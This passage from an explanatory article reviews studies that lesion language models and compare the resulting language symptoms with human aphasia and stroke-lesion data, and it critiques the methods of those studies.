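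Roll and colleagues collected 112,426 answers from the lesioned models to about 20 prompts, which tested writing connected text, understanding words and sentences, and repeating phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer showed any of 21 symptoms, such as leaving out function words, drifting off topic or repeating the same phrase.

Feed-forward and attention lesions did about the same amount of harm, with at least one symptom appearing in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward lesions more often led to vague content, stock phrases and wandering from the prompt, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the forms of words. The difference went in the same direction in all five models and remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that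 caused similar numbers of symptoms.

The difference was reliable but small. Roll and colleagues combined the differences across all the symptoms into a single distance between the two symptom profiles, which was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. A single answer would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of component was damaged. The difference also doesn't imply that attention heads and MLPs do separate jobs, because both could contribute to every task in different proportions, as with the javelin and the shot.

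Symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Missing function words, missing word endings and very short sentences peaked after lesions to the earliest layers, and most problems with meaning peaked in the first half of the network. False starts and errors in the sounds of words, which the scorer had to judge from written text, peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the network caused almost no symptoms. Roll and colleagues found this order surprising because choosing sounds seems simpler than constructing meaning. They suggest that the early layers may determine what to express, and the layers nearer the output may determine its form.

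The order of the deficits may instead reflect the severity of the damage, not a sequence of processing stages. An early partial lesion corrupts the input to nearly the whole network, so it probably does more harm than a later one of the same size. Severe damage may disrupt the grammar and sense of a sentence, while milder damage may cause false starts. Comparing early and late lesions that cause the same overall loss would help to separate these explanations.

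Roll and colleagues are cautious about their method for a related reason, which is that removing weights can put a model into states unlike any that occurred during training. They therefore interpret a lesion profile as a "controlled stress test" and not as evidence of what a component normally does on its own. They got similar results when they replaced the weights with their average instead of zero, so the findings are less likely to depend on that choice. Larger models were harder to impair. In a model with 7 billion weights, lesions to single layers caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions reappeared only when the researchers lesioned several layers together.

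Other researchers had reported that lesioned language models reproduce particular types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues checked this against 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Some lesions did resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but the overall patterns were very different:

| Symptom | Human samples | Language models, mostly lesioned |
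|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in humans and models. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language specialists scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of 255 samples from language models did. Roll and colleagues infer that aphasia syndromes depend on how the human brain happens to be organised and are not an inevitable result of disrupting language. This is plausible, but the two systems differ in much more than organisation. The models learned from text alone, and they always output their most probable next token, which tends to produce repetition loops.

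### Stroke patients as an external standard

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue that the long record of which brain injuries cause which language errors could serve as an independent standard for interpretability findings. They say researchers judge these findings by benchmarks or by measures internal to the model. Three members of the team, including Fridriksson, are affiliated with the company ALLT.AI, and the team describes part of its method as patented.

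They began with patients whose strokes had damaged only the left hemisphere, 214 of whom had taken a picture-naming test and 184 a sentence-completion test. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted an equation that predicts how much of the region is damaged from the proportion of each type of error a patient made. The best predictions explained about a quarter of the variation in damage between patients when based on naming errors, and about a fifth when based on sentence-completion errors.

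They then damaged a language model with 13 billion weights by adding random noise to some of the weights in one layer at a time, and gave it the same tests. The equations converted the model's errors into a predicted brain lesion. They found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, averaged their real lesions, and checked whether the prediction resembled this average more than it resembled the lesions of five random patients. It did in 67.1% of 1,987 conditions for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion, compared with about half expected if the matching made no difference. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

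This result supports the standard less than it appears to. The equations were derived from the same patients whose lesions served as the check, and they are designed to give people with similar errors similar predicted lesions. Feeding them a plausible, made-up list of errors should therefore also produce a predicted lesion resembling those of patients who make such errors. The same objection applies to the finding that errors of meaning mapped onto one set of brain regions and errors of sound onto another, since that association was already in the patient data used to derive the equations. The test does show some overlap in behaviour, because it could have failed if the model's errors had been unlike any patient's. Comparing the model with invented error profiles would show whether its organisation contributes anything more.

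Fridriksson and colleagues say that a match between the model's errors and the patients' would not mean that the model and the brain work in the same way, and they report failures that look alike but probably have different causes. A patient who gives no answer may be searching for a word, while a heavily damaged model may give none because it can no longer generate text. The patients are also not a neutral standard, because they had chronic aphasia and their errors reflect whatever they relearned as well as what the stroke destroyed.

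The two studies also had different results on which layers matter most. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of meaning peaked after damage to layers 8 to 20 of 40, in the first half of the network, as in the smaller models. But their model was relatively robust to damage in its first five layers, while Roll and colleagues found that early layers mattered most. One team added noise in proportion to the weights and the other set weights to zero, and the models and tests differed too. Guest and colleagues found, with much smaller networks, that changing the method of damage can be enough to change which abilities seem most vulnerable.
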